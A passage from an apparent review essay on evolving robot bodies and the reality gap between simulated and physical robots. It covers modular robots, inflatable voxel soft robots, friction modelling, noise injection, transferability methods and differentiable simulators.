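score = distance × 0.8ᵇ

where b is the number of broken connections. A robot that lost one module could still beat an intact robot by travelling more than 25 per cent farther. Every motor followed a sine wave, and evolution could change only the wave's phase, meaning how far each motor ran ahead of or behind the others. Each trial lasted 38 seconds, but the first six did not count because some robots jerked about before settling into a gait.

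The winners had a median score of about 2.27 m in simulation, and a few travelled more than 3 m. The median robot had nine modules, including the base, and lost none of them. Many had two or three short limbs that pushed the base along, and some of these limbs turned over like wheels. Robots with longer limbs moved more like snakes, using the base as part of the body.

All 30 robots took less than five minutes to assemble, with a median of 191 seconds, whereas printing a Golem body took at least 12 hours. Identical modules are easy to attach to the wrong face, or rotated by half a turn, which reverses their motion. A camera tool therefore read markers on the modules and showed the person assembling the robot whether each was in the right place.

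Moreno and Faiña then tested every robot five times on a real floor. Eleven of the 30 robots travelled less than 0.8 m, about a third of the median score in simulation. Six of these lost a connection, two had too little grip to move much, and three went round in circles and finished near where they had started. The other robots generally moved in the intended way but did not get as far as in simulation. Moreno and Faiña blame differences in friction, module shape and magnet strength. They had also limited the motors to 25 revolutions per minute, but this probably mattered little once a robot had settled into its gait, because the sine wave never required more than 15. The results support a more cautious conclusion than theirs, which is that the real robots can reproduce the performance of the simulated ones, "considering the reality gap".

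Part of the loss appeared in simulation, before anyone built a robot. The simulation used in evolution was deterministic, so the same robot always produced the same result. When Moreno and Faiña simulated the winners again with slight noise in the motors' target positions, most travelled less far. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, which is about half a degree if the unit is radians. Evolution had evidently favoured some gaits that depended on an exact sequence of movements, even though every module in the robots existed as hardware.

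The six broken robots show that measuring a module doesn't guarantee that its connections will hold. Moreno and Faiña knew the strength of the connectors and set the simulated limit below it. But whether a connection holds also depends on the load from impacts and friction, which the simulator has to predict. *Gait Generation Balancing Joint Load and Mobility for Legged Modular Robots* (2026) addresses a similar problem through the controller, by searching for gaits that move the robot without overloading joints that detach easily.

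A simulated module also has only the limits programmed into it. *Centralized and Decentralized Control* simulates the same EMERGE module with unbreakable connections and joints that can exert unlimited force. A robot evolved in that simulation would consist of real parts, but it might need more strength than those parts have.

The circling robots are an easier problem. They had no sensors and could not correct their course. Lan, van Hooft and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots*, gave three modular robots a camera and a controller that weakened the joints on whichever side the robot needed to turn towards. The robots were a "spider", a "gecko" and their offspring, which combined features of both. In simulation, their controllers learned only to walk straight ahead, with 1,500 trials of 60 seconds for each robot. On a real floor, all three approached fixed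 targets to the left, right and front in five repeated trials, and also followed a moving target. Steering by camera can therefore compensate for some of the errors that sent EMERGE robots in circles, though these tests do not show that the robots walked as fast as in simulation.

### Modules that can move by themselves

Yu and colleagues started with a much more capable module in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (*PNAS*, 2026). Each module has two rigid links joined at a sphere, and is 62 cm long when fully extended. The sphere contains a motor, a battery, sensors and a small computer. With only one motor, a single module can roll, turn on the spot and jump. Random movements of the joint were enough to make it jump, without any training.

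Yu and colleagues searched for designs using Bayesian optimisation, which is not evolutionary in the strict sense, although Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes the results as evolved. They first trained a neural network on 500,000 random trees of two to five modules to compress a tree into eight numbers and turn eight numbers back into a tree. Bayesian optimisation then searched the space of those eight numbers, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which design to try next. For each design, the program compared 4,096 starting poses, trained a controller from the best one by reinforcement learning, and added the resulting score to the model. The compression seems to have helped, since a search of the uncompressed trees found worse designs.

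The team built three of the designs that the search found, with three, four and five modules, and a five-module quadruped they had designed by hand. The trained controllers ran on the physical robots without further adjustment. During training, the simulator had randomly varied the robots' mass, shape, friction and motor properties and added noise to the sensors and commands. At each step, a module also had a 50% chance of repeating its previous command, which imitated delays in the wireless connection.

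On a flat surface, the three designs found by search ranked in the same order of speed as in simulation, with the three-module robot fastest and the five-module robot slowest. This is better than Golem's result, where the order was reversed, but three robots would keep their order by chance one time in six. The order would also be the same if every robot lost half its speed.

The robots' movements are stronger evidence of successful transfer. The modules served as legs in the three-module robot and as arms, tails or backbones in other arrangements. The robots crossed sand, mud, grass, gravel and tree roots. A five-module robot jumped and turned 66 degrees in the air, and when someone flipped it upside down, it twisted itself upright and resumed walking. Golem's quasi-static simulator could not have represented a jump. But the project does not isolate the effect of the modules, because the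 robots also had sensors and their controllers were trained under random variation, both of which probably helped.

### The case for modules and the designer's assumptions

Prefabricated modules save time. One set of EMERGE parts can form 30 different robots, each taking a few minutes to assemble. Moreno and Faiña also describe earlier tests in which a robot arm attached and detached modules. This would allow evolution to run in hardware without a person assembling every body.

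Measuring a module once is useful, but it does not capture everything that affects an assembled robot. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* reports that most of its physical robots scored below their simulated versions. Assembly by hand left gaps between modules, which measurements of a single module cannot capture, so the robots' dimensions did not exactly match the simulation. The robots also moved faster on a full battery than on a low one, so a measurement taken on a full battery becomes less accurate as the battery runs down.

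Modules also make damage easier to deal with. An EMERGE robot that comes apart only needs to be reconnected, and a new module can replace a broken one. Yu and colleagues trained a controller to cope with missing modules, using recordings of the simulated quadruped both intact and with different limbs removed. The controller received no information about which modules were still attached. They tested it on the physical quadruped with one hind limb missing, with both missing, and with only one module left. In all three cases it moved the robot farther than the original controller did. However, one remote computer calculated every module's movements, so the experiments did not show that the robot can keep working without any central part.

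Yu and colleagues connected the modules with nuts and bolts, which withstand violent movement but take longer to fasten than magnets and do not release harmlessly when overloaded.

The main objection to prefabricated modules comes from Lipson and Pollack's argument that larger parts carry more of their designer's assumptions. *Reusability vs Morphological Space in Physical Robot Evolution* (2020) presents the EMERGE approach as giving up some possible bodies in exchange for speed and reuse. Moreno and Faiña add that connectors restrict where modules can go and make robots larger and heavier, though a smaller space of bodies can also make good ones quicker to find.

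The 2026 robots weaken this objection in one respect, because their large modules are not limited to a few familiar bodies. Five modules can be arranged in about 100 billion ways, and the same module can serve as a leg or as part of a spine. The search also found the four- and five-module robots although nothing required them to be symmetrical.

But people still made many of the important choices. Every robot in the project moves by turning rigid links about a central joint, because that is the only way the module can move. The module could already roll and jump, so the search did not have to find a powerful limb, whereas Golem's search had to find the changing signal that a motor needs. For the three-module robot, Yu and colleagues also favoured tall, symmetrical poses and rejected designs with more than one unpaired limb. Golem's arrow became symmetrical without any such rule.

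The quadruped in the damage experiments was a human design, and the compressed encoding apparently could not represent it. When Yu and colleagues encoded and then decoded it, the result had a longer spine and only one hind limb. The restriction came from the encoding, since the modules could form the quadruped.

I think the 2026 results show that a good module can make up for much of the freedom that evolution loses, at least for legged locomotion. They do not show that evolution would have produced such a module. Biorobotics Lab's *Modular Robotics* (2023) lists as an open question how to choose a set of modules for a range of tasks and optimise the design of each one. Answering it would let a search make some of the choices Yu and colleagues made by hand, but someone would still have to choose the motors and materials the search could use.

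## Evolving soft robots on a lattice of cubes

Yu and colleagues' search could vary where modules were placed but not what they were made of. Evolution can also vary the material when the robot is built from voxels, which are cubes on a regular three-dimensional grid. The genotype determines whether each grid position is empty and, if not, which material fills it. Passive materials deform only when something pushes or pulls them, while actuated materials swell and shrink on command. A voxel robot therefore needs no hinges or motors, because it moves by changing the volume of parts of its body.

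Every voxel body is an arrangement of a few kinds of small, standard cube, so voxels seem to combine the advantages of Golem's small parts and of prefabricated modules. But a body can be built only if someone can make the cubes, join them and power them.

### Bodies as patterns of material

In *Evolving Amorphous Robots*, Hiller and Lipson (2010) wanted to evolve bodies without separate links, more like an earthworm or an amoeba than Sims's jointed blocks. Their genotypes described a density for each material at every point in space, rather than listing the voxels one by one. The program placed a voxel only where the densities added up to more than a threshold, and made it from whichever material was densest there.

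Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, selected voxel robots for speed and compared a direct encoding with a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. A CPPN passes the coordinates of a point through a network of simple functions and outputs a density. A sine function in the network produces repeated features, and an absolute value produces symmetry. A single mutation can therefore reshape a whole region of the body, much as one changed rule in a Lindenmayer system lengthens every leg. Robots evolved with CPPNs were faster than those evolved with the direct encoding. Speed also increased as the researchers allowed more materials.

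The 2010 work used an imaginary actuated material, which Hiller and Lipson called an ideal volumetric actuator. It expanded equally in all directions when the program raised a notional temperature, like a metal with an enormous coefficient of thermal expansion. Printers could already combine rigid plastic and soft rubber in one object, but unlike Golem's robots, these robots evolved from a material that nobody could print yet. Hiller and Lipson described this lack as a significant missing link. In some experiments, they also exaggerated the way the body stuck to the floor and then slipped.

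### Point masses joined by beams

Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, set out the physics behind Voxelyze, the open-source simulator that later voxel projects adopted. Each voxel becomes a point mass at the centre of its cube, free to move and rotate. An elastic beam connects it to every neighbour that shares a face with it, and resists stretching, shearing, bending and twisting. For voxels of width l,

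stretching stiffness of a beam = E × l

E between two different materials = 2E₁E₂ ÷ (E₁ + E₂)

where E is the stiffness of the material. The second formula treats the beam as two springs joined end to end. If one voxel is 100 times stiffer than its neighbour, the beam between them is only about twice as stiff as a beam of the softer material alone, because the soft half does almost all the stretching.

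To actuate a voxel, the program changes the rest length of its beams:

rest length = original length × (1 + average expansion coefficient × change in temperature)

The beams then push the point masses apart or pull them together. If one side of the body swells more than the other, the body bends.

The simulator advances this mesh of masses and beams by a form of the Euler method, which gave Sims's swimmers their free energy. Hiller and Lipson's version differs in one detail. It updates a mass's momentum first and then uses the new momentum to move the mass, whereas the version described earlier uses the old velocity. For a mass on a spring, this is enough to stop the energy from growing at every step, as long as the steps are short. Hiller and Lipson set the limit from the beam with the highest natural frequency:

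time step < 1 ÷ (2π√(k/m))

where k is the beam's stiffness and m the smaller of the two masses it connects. They also damped the beams so that numerical errors would not accumulate. Cubes on a lattice, like Golem's bars, offer no protection of their own against such errors.

Hiller and Lipson tested the simulator on cantilever beams, which are fixed at one end and free at the other. A thin simulated beam bent by 0.822 mm under load, compared with a theoretical value of 0.823 mm. In their table, its first six natural frequencies are between 4 and 10 per cent above the theoretical values. These tests check elasticity, but none involved a body moving across a floor.

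The simulator uses the Coulomb model for friction with the floor. A resting voxel stays still until the sideways force on it exceeds the force pressing it down multiplied by a static coefficient. Once the voxel slides, the floor resists with a constant force set by a kinetic coefficient, which is usually smaller. The simulated floor is only as stiff as the voxel touching it, because a stiffer floor would require shorter time steps, so voxels can sink into it noticeably. Hiller and Lipson considered the resulting behaviour qualitatively appropriate. Lipson was more cautious in *Challenges and Opportunities for Design, Simulation, and Fabrication of Soft Robots* (2014), writing that even a physically correct simulator does not automatically match reality, because someone has to calibrate friction, damping and other coefficients by experiment.

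### A foam robot in a pressure chamber

Hiller and Lipson eventually found that silicone foam was a real substitute for the ideal actuator. Closed-cell foam contains sealed bubbles, so it expands when the surrounding air pressure falls and contracts when it rises. Open-cell foam lets air in and out and keeps its size, so it is a suitable passive material.

They evolved a crawling robot from these two materials in about two days on one four-core computer, according to *An automatically designed locomoting blob robot*, a web page about the project. They cut the outline of each layer with a laser and glued the layers together. The materials cost less than a dollar, and the robot survived being stamped on. When they put it in a chamber and cycled the pressure, it crawled across the floor with what Lipson called the correct kinematics. The robot's performance differed from the simulation by 15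 per cent, according to the abstract of their *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Soft Robots* (2012), as reproduced on Alex's Notes, a website of reading notes.

An error of 15 per cent is far better than the results for Golem's arrow and pusher, but it comes from a single robot. That robot drew its power from its surroundings, so it could not leave the chamber, and all its closed-cell foam had to swell and shrink at the same time. In Angus and colleagues' terms, it is viable only if the chamber counts as part of the equipment.

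### A silicone robot that changed shape but did not walk

Inflatable voxels do not need a chamber, because air can reach them through tubes. In *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*, Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019) built a four-legged robot from 140 hollow silicone cubes to find out whether a damaged robot could recover by changing its shape.

In simulation, researchers removed parts of a walking quadruped in nine ways. For each kind of damage, they evolved either a new controller for the damaged body or a new resting shape that would work with the old controller. The new shapes recovered at least as much of the lost walking distance as the new controllers did, and often more. When the robot had lost all four legs, the evolved shapes usually had new ones, formed by swelling the voxels at the corners, although the fitness score rewarded only distance.

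Kriegman and colleagues then tried to reproduce two of the evolved shapes in silicone. They connected the voxels meant to swell to a single air line and punctured the others so they could collapse. The robot bent roughly as intended but did not reach the target shapes. The outer voxels inflated more than the inner ones, and a leg that should have slid inwards under the body stuck to the surface. The robot stood on a glass dish because it could not fully support its own weight. When the researchers pumped the pressure up and down, the robot did not travel.

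The physical robot had little chance of walking because its air supply was so different from the simulated one. In simulation, each voxel swelled and shrank with its own timing. Its resting width could range from a quarter of normal to twice normal, and its volume from one sixty-fourth to eight times normal. In the silicone robot, 44 voxels shared one air inlet and pulsed in unison, so the robot throbbed in place. The physical robot had all the cubes, but the simulation had left out the tubes and valves needed to control them separately, much as Golem's genotype had left out wires and batteries.

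### All the designs that eight cubes allow

In *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) followed this with a much more systematic test to measure how the reality gap varies with the body. Of the 24 earlier transfer studies they listed, 15 had built only one body, and none had built more than 16.

They halved the width of the voxels to 1.5 cm and kept the walls 1 mm thick. Each voxel then weighed 1.2 g instead of 4.3 g, which solved the weight problem. They also limited the robots to a lattice two voxels wide, two deep and two high. Each of the eight positions could be empty, passive or actuated, which gives

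3⁸ = 6,561 designs

Many of these designs are the same robot given a quarter or half turn on the floor. If we count each such group as one design, 1,665 remain, including the empty lattice.

The design space was small enough to search without an evolutionary algorithm. Kriegman and colleagues simulated all 6,561 designs with Voxelyze in under two hours, so the highest score they found was the true maximum in the simulator.

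The actuated voxels all swelled together, four times a second, by up to 90 per cent of their volume, and then returned to their resting size. The researchers did not let them shrink any further, because real silicone cubes buckle when someone draws the air out, and buckling is difficult to simulate. After a quarter of a second to settle, each design had 15 cycles in which to move. Its score was the straight-line distance between where its centre of mass started and where it ended:

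score = √(Δx² + Δy²)

A cube of eight actuated voxels scored zero because it swelled evenly and did not travel. A robot needed some asymmetry in its shape or in the placement of its actuated voxels to travel.

Kriegman and colleagues built 108 of the designs, including the 100 with the highest scores, and actuated nine. The other 99 show that people can make the bodies, but they provide no evidence about movement. For the nine moving robots, the physical test differed from the simulation in several ways:

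| | Simulation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a resting voxel | 1 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Actuation | Volume increased by up to 90% | Air at a pressure of 6 kPa |
| Floor | Static coefficient 1, kinetic coefficient 0.5 | Surface covered with cornstarch to reduce friction |
| Cycles compared | 23 | 90, in each of three trials |

### The right distance in the wrong direction

The two designs that travelled farthest in simulation also travelled farthest in reality. If the two rankings were unrelated, the top two of nine would match only one time in 36. Golem's three robots, by contrast, finished in the reverse of their simulated order.

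However, both of the best designs consisted of a flat square of four voxels with a fifth attached as a limb, while the other seven designs filled the whole cube. The simulator may have been right only that a limb helps. The simulated and real distances are hard to compare because the real robots had almost four times as many cycles.

A more serious problem was that the simulated and silicone robots moved in opposite directions in both designs. In one design, the limb was actuated and the square was passive. The simulated robot pushed itself away from its limb, while the silicone robot used the limb to pull itself along. In the other design, the square was actuated, and again the simulated robot pushed while the silicone robot pulled.

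The score concealed differences in direction because squaring Δx and Δy removes their signs. Suppose a simulated robot ends up 5 cm east of its starting point and the real one 5 cm west. Both score 5 cm, so the reality gap in the score is zero, although the robots end up 10 cm apart, the farthest possible at that score. Kriegman and colleagues concluded that the gap looked small when they measured net displacement and much wider when they measured velocity, which includes direction.

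Ignoring direction is reasonable when the aim is to find any body that moves. If the score had been distance towards a target, however, the simulator would have given a high score to a robot that crawls away from the target in reality. In Golem, the mechanism of movement had transferred to reality better than the distance travelled. The two best silicone robots kept their high rank for distance, but their mechanism was the reverse of the simulated one.

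### Why no friction setting worked

Kriegman and colleagues first tried to correct the headings by changing the simulator's settings. They tested a grid of values for several parameters, including the static and kinetic friction coefficients. No pair of coefficients made all nine robots move in the right direction.

The simulated contact between robot and floor might have been too coarse. In the original simulation, each voxel has a single point mass, so it touches the floor in only one place, whereas a real silicone cube can rest on a whole face. The researchers replaced every voxel with 27 smaller ones, three along each edge, and repeated the search over friction values, but still found no pair that worked for all nine.

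They concluded that the Coulomb model itself may be too simple for this kind of movement. It makes friction depend only on how hard a part presses on the floor. Soft materials also adhere to surfaces or interlock with them, which produces a resistance that grows with the area of contact. A model that includes both effects would be

greatest friction before sliding = μN + τA

where μ is the friction coefficient, N the force pressing the part down, A the contact area and τ the shear strength of the contact. The Coulomb model leaves out τA.

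A friction term proportional to contact area can change which part of a robot slides. Suppose a swollen voxel presses on the floor with a force of 2 over an area of 1, in arbitrary units, and a flat voxel presses with a force of 1 over an area of 3. With μ = 0.5 and no area term, the swollen voxel resists a sideways force of up to 1.0 and the flat one up to 0.5, so the flat voxel slides if the two push against each other. With an area coefficient τ = 0.5, the limits become 1.5 and 2.0, and the swollen voxel slides instead.

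The example also suggests why changing the friction coefficients did not help. In the Coulomb model, doubling μ doubles both limits, so the same voxel still slides. The ratio of static to kinetic friction can make some difference, because a sliding part resists less than one at rest, and the researchers were right to vary both coefficients. But no choice of coefficients makes friction depend on area.

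Majidi and colleagues had reported evidence for such a reversal in 2013, showing that an undulating soft robot's direction of travel depends on the friction coefficient and shear strength of the surface. On a slippery surface, the robot anchored itself at its expanded section and pulled the flat part along. On a surface with high shear strength, it did the opposite.

Kriegman and colleagues offered their diagnosis as a hypothesis, and this evidence does not confirm it. They did not report a value of τ for the silicone on cornstarch, or add the missing term to the simulator to see whether it corrected the headings. The real voxels also differed from the simulated ones in size and in how they inflated. The experiment does show that a simulator can mispredict how a buildable body moves. The researchers had made the winning bodies by hand in silicone, and neither finer voxels nor different friction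 coefficients corrected the simulation.

### Voxel bodies that stay in simulation

Many researchers who evolve voxel robots never build them. *Evolution Gym* (2022), or EvoGym, has become a standard platform for this work. It simulates soft robots in two dimensions and offers more than 30 tasks, from crossing varied terrain to manipulating objects. The search algorithms tested in the paper could not solve the hardest tasks.

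Each EvoGym cell is empty, rigid, soft, a horizontal actuator or a vertical actuator. The commonly used five-by-five grid therefore allows 5²⁵ patterns, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. EvoGym accepts every pattern that forms a single connected body, even if nobody could build it. For example, a horizontal actuator changes its width on command, whereas the silicone cubes swell in every direction and buckle when they shrink. Each actuator also receives its own signal, but no cell type represents a valve, a pump or a battery.

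Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, used EvoGym to study how long each body's controller should train before selection. In a box-carrying task, some bodies learned quickly but soon stopped improving, while others started slowly and ended up much better. Among the high-performing bodies, learning speed and final performance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Stopping training early therefore favoured fast learners over bodies that would eventually perform better. To correct this, they extended training only while selection showed this bias, which took up to 80 per cent less computation than training every controller fully.

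This result is about how to search, and a better search method is useful with any simulator. The result cannot show, however, that the winning bodies would work in reality. Song, Yang and colleagues relied on simulation because of what they call the prohibitive cost of physical fabrication. Cost is a good reason not to build every candidate, but a weaker reason not to build a few winners. Kriegman and colleagues' parts list for fifty robots came to $622, including the moulding machine, though that figure excludes labour and covers robots with at most eight voxels.

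Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*. They train a neural network to propose bodies that resemble earlier successes, and prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges on the best possible designs. They describe this guarantee as "largely ensuring reliability for real-world deployment". The proof does not support that conclusion, because "best" means best in simulation. Kriegman and colleagues had a firmer guarantee, since they simulated all 6,561 designs, yet two of their leading robots moved backwards when built.

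In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (2026), an actuated voxel can deform only within a range of 0.6 to 1.6 along one axis. This resembles a physical limit, and would be a buildability constraint if it came from a real actuator. Each of these voxels also contains a neural network that receives the speeds and areas of neighbouring voxels and the distance to the nearest object, so a physical version would need sensors in or around every cube.

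*Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025) comes closer to including a manufacturing requirement. It uses Voxelyze to score devices made of active and passive voxels, and surrounds each device with a passive enclosure. The enclosure represents the bioreactor that would supply a living muscle actuator with nutrients. The evolved designs therefore have to work with at least one part of the equipment a real device would need.

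### What inflatable voxels have changed

Earlier soft robots were also built from repeated pressurised cells. Correll (2014) described belt-shaped robots of identical cells that used sensors to move and climb slopes, and reported that a spring-and-mass model represented them accurately. But Lipson complained in the same year that soft robotics had no standard components, so every project had to start almost from nothing. Kriegman and colleagues' kit was a step towards such components, because a laboratory can mould the same silicone cube repeatedly and supply air to it without a pressure chamber.

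Better manufacturing also allows evolution to design the actuator itself. *Automated Synthesis of Bending Pneumatic Soft Actuators* (2022) combined a genetic algorithm with a detailed three-dimensional simulation of how soft material deforms under air pressure, and fabricated the results. Its survey of earlier work found no other project that combined three-dimensional nonlinear simulation, free choice of geometry and fabricated results. However, designing a bending actuator is a narrower problem than designing a whole robot that has to grip a floor.

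Song, Yang and colleagues cite pneumatic chambers, including those that Legrand and colleagues described in 2023, among the advances narrowing the gap between simulation and reality. They also mention robots made from living cells, some of which began as voxel designs, as Kriegman describes in a doctoral thesis. The cubes in the 2019 kit are permanently glued together, so each new design needs new cubes. Cubes that come apart, like EMERGE's magnetic modules, would avoid that, but researchers would still have to route air to every group of voxels that moves separately and predict which part of the robot will slide.

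## Making the simulator more trustworthy, or doing without it

In several cases the simulator was wrong even though the body could be built. The silicone robots that crawled backwards consisted entirely of cubes that people could make, and Golem's pusher and the EMERGE robots that came apart also used real parts.

These failures support a rival approach, which leaves the body unconstrained and corrects the evaluation. A physics exploit is an error in the score, so correcting the error removes the exploit from every body that could use it, including bodies nobody has thought of. A rule about parts removes the exploit only if the rule happens to exclude those bodies. Such a rule also excludes good designs, and someone has to revise it whenever the printer or the motors change. When Sims repaired his integration method, his creatures could still take any shape his graphs could describe.

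This approach leaves manufacturing as a separate problem. The only argument for it is that buildable designs will then behave as they did in simulation.

### Noise and randomised physics

One way to keep evolution from relying on a simulator's details is to make them vary. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much variation to add. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled research robot 5.8 cm across, and began by measuring its motors and sensors. For each infrared sensor, for example, the simulator traced ten rays and computed

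sensor value = sum over rays of cos φ × (a/d² + b)

where φ is the angle at which a ray leaves the sensor and d its distance to the nearest object. The constants a and b came from measurements of the real robot.

Jakobi and colleagues then evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. They used three levels of noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and double that amount. Each combination had five runs, which made 30 in total. They loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot and gave each a mark out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average marks were:

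| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Approaching the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were subjective and each average covers only five runs, but the measured noise level came first in both tasks. One of the failures shows why. Without noise, one controller always turned through exactly ninety degrees, which took the simulated robot round the room indefinitely. The real robot turned by a slightly different angle each time, so it drifted off this circuit. It then hit obstacles because its network did not respond to anything on one side.

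Evolution can exploit a simulator's noise, as it can other features of the simulator. A lamp-seeking controller evolved with double noise came to depend on that noise. When the robot faced the lamp, the readings from its two light sensors were slightly too weak to drive it forwards, but in simulation the noise occasionally pushed both over the threshold. On the real robot, which had less noise, the same controller jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

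Jakobi and colleagues also wanted to know whether noise could blur the faults that remain in any simulator, but they called their evidence inconclusive. Later in the 1990s, Jakobi developed the idea into what he called minimal simulations. The researcher first lists the few interactions that the desired behaviour needs and that the simulator can model reasonably well. Every other detail of the simulation varies randomly between trials. A controller that relies on one of these details scores well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore them. The listed interactions also vary slightly, to allow for errors in measuring them. Jakobi applied the method to the Khepera and to an eight-legged walking robot, among others.

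A researcher who knows the robot can write such a list in advance. This is harder if the body evolves, because the interactions that matter change with it. For example, friction under the belly is irrelevant if the robot walks but crucial if it drags itself along.

Randomising physical parameters applies the same principle to quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength. The program draws a value for each at the start of a trial and keeps it until the end. Noise that changes at every step largely cancels out. If each of 100 steps has an independent error of about 1 mm, the total error is typically about 10 mm, whereas a friction value that shortens every step by 1 mm leaves the robot 100 mm short.

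Suppose one gait covers 100 cm when the friction coefficient is 0.5 but only 20 cm at other values, while a second gait covers 60 cm whatever the friction. The first gait scores higher in a simulator with the coefficient fixed at 0.5. If the program instead draws the coefficient from 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with equal probability, the first gait averages 36 cm and the second scores higher. This protects against a wrong value, but if the real coefficient is 0.5, the robot travels 40 cm less than it could have.

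Yu and colleagues used this method for their modular robots, the most impressive recent transfer of designs found by search. But each body consisted of copies of a single module, whose properties the team could measure, so the result is weaker evidence about bodies with parts that have just evolved.

Randomisation also varies only the quantities that the simulator models. Varying the friction coefficient, however widely, would not have reproduced the adhesion that Kriegman and colleagues suspected in their silicone cubes.

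### Using physical trials to correct the search

A few tests on a real robot can show which of a simulator's assumptions are wrong. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson used such tests to build the simulator itself. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and sensors for joint angle and tilt. The control program started without a description of how the parts were connected, and worked it out as follows:

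1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A search program produced 15 candidate models of the body, each a small simulation that tried to reproduce the tilt readings so far.
3. The program looked for a new movement on which the 15 models disagreed most, and the robot performed it.
4. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate model and searched for a way to make it move forward.

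The third step saves physical trials. If every model predicts the same tilt for a movement, performing that movement cannot show which model is right. Over 30 repetitions, this procedure found the correct arrangement of limbs more often than two versions that used random movements, although all three used 16 movements and about 250,000 simulations.

The team then produced 30 gaits on the best model and ran them all on the robot. The robot clearly tended to move forward, which it did not do with 30 random gaits, although the distances differed from the predictions. When part of a leg came off, the same procedure identified the shorter leg and produced a different gait that moved the robot forward again.

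Bongard and colleagues thought the remaining errors were probably due to friction and to symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way. Their models had to match tilt readings, and a model can do that well and still be wrong about how the feet slide.

The transferability approach, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux published in 2012, leaves the simulator's errors in place and steers evolution away from them. Its starting point is that the best controllers in simulation often exploit badly modelled effects, so that simulated fitness and successful transfer conflict. The algorithm runs a few controllers on the physical robot and measures how far the real behaviour of each differs from the simulated one. From these cases, a regression model learns to predict the difference for controllers that have only run in simulation. Evolution then has two objectives:

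maximise simulated fitness

minimise predicted difference between simulation and reality

The algorithm keeps each controller unless another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Suppose that gait A covers 1,300 mm in simulation with a predicted difference of 900 mm, gait B covers 950 mm with a difference of 50 mm, and gait C covers 900 mm with a difference of 300 mm. B is better than C on both objectives, so the algorithm discards C. It keeps A and B, and the experimenter can choose B for the real robot. From time to time, the algorithm tests another controller on the real robot and updates its predictions.

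Koos and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot and on a quadruped with eight motors. In both cases, after about ten physical experiments, they found controllers that performed and transferred well.

The transferability approach can miss the best real gaits because the search avoids behaviours the simulator gets wrong. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, warn that such methods may favour simple behaviours without dynamic effects because these are easier to simulate. Golem's quasi-static simulator imposed a similar limit from the start. The transferability approach at least bases the limit on physical tests, so a fast gait can survive if the simulator predicts it well.

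### Following gradients through the simulator

Some recent simulators are differentiable, meaning that they can compute how a robot's score would change if each of its design parameters changed slightly. Ordinary evolution has to try a mutation to find out whether it helps. With a differentiable simulator, the program can improve all the parameters at once by repeating

new parameters = old parameters + step size × ∂(distance)/∂(parameters)

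The program finds the derivatives by working backwards through the simulated motion. The robot's final position depends on the forces in the last time step, which depend on its position one step earlier and on the design, and so on back to the start. The chain rule combines these dependencies. One backward pass gives the derivative for every parameter, whereas estimating the derivatives by changing one parameter at a time would take a separate simulation for each.

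Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used this method to design a walking robot in ten simulations, one of the initial body and one after each of nine revisions. A run of Golem took about 100,000 simulations. The initial body was random and had no legs, and legs appeared during the revisions. When the researchers built the final design, it kept the behaviour that the program had optimised.

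A gradient cannot be used to decide whether to add a leg, because a robot cannot have a small fraction of an extra joint. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), Strgar and colleagues therefore used mutation to add, remove and rearrange body parts, and gradients to train a controller for each body. They built one of the resulting designs, and it also kept its simulated behaviour. *SurGE* (2026) uses gradients to guide the evolution of legged robots with parallel elasticity, in which springs share the load with the motors.

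These methods make the search faster but do not make the simulator more accurate. If the friction model is wrong, its gradient leads towards designs that benefit from the error. The force on a foot changes abruptly when it touches the floor, so a small change in leg length can have a large effect that the derivative does not predict. Simulating a softer floor makes the derivatives more useful but may be less realistic.

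A shorter search may nevertheless find fewer exploits. As a simplified example, suppose that all designs are equally good and that the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. On average, the simulator's estimate for the top-scoring design will then be about 15 cm too high in a search of ten designs and about 44 cm too high in a search of 100,000. These figures do not apply directly to Matthews and colleagues' robot, because revisions guided by a gradient are not independent. Building one design from each project cannot show whether the shorter search found fewer exploits either. A more certain advantage of running only ten simulations is that each one can be much more detailed.

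### A different reality gap for every body

The main objection to relying on a corrected simulator is that a correction for one body may not suit the next. Jakobi and colleagues, Bongard and colleagues, and Koos and colleagues all worked with robots that people had designed in advance. When bodies evolve,

real score = simulated score − gap for this body and controller

and the last term can change with every mutation. A different body puts different loads on its motors and touches the floor with different parts. For selection, this variation does more harm than the size of the gap. If every robot travelled 30 cm less in reality than in simulation, the best one would still come first.

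Fitting a separate model to every body would be impractical. Bongard and colleagues' method uses 16 physical movements per robot, so covering one run of Golem would require building 100,000 robots and performing 1.6 million movements. Researchers can test only a few bodies and have to assume that the corrections hold for the others.

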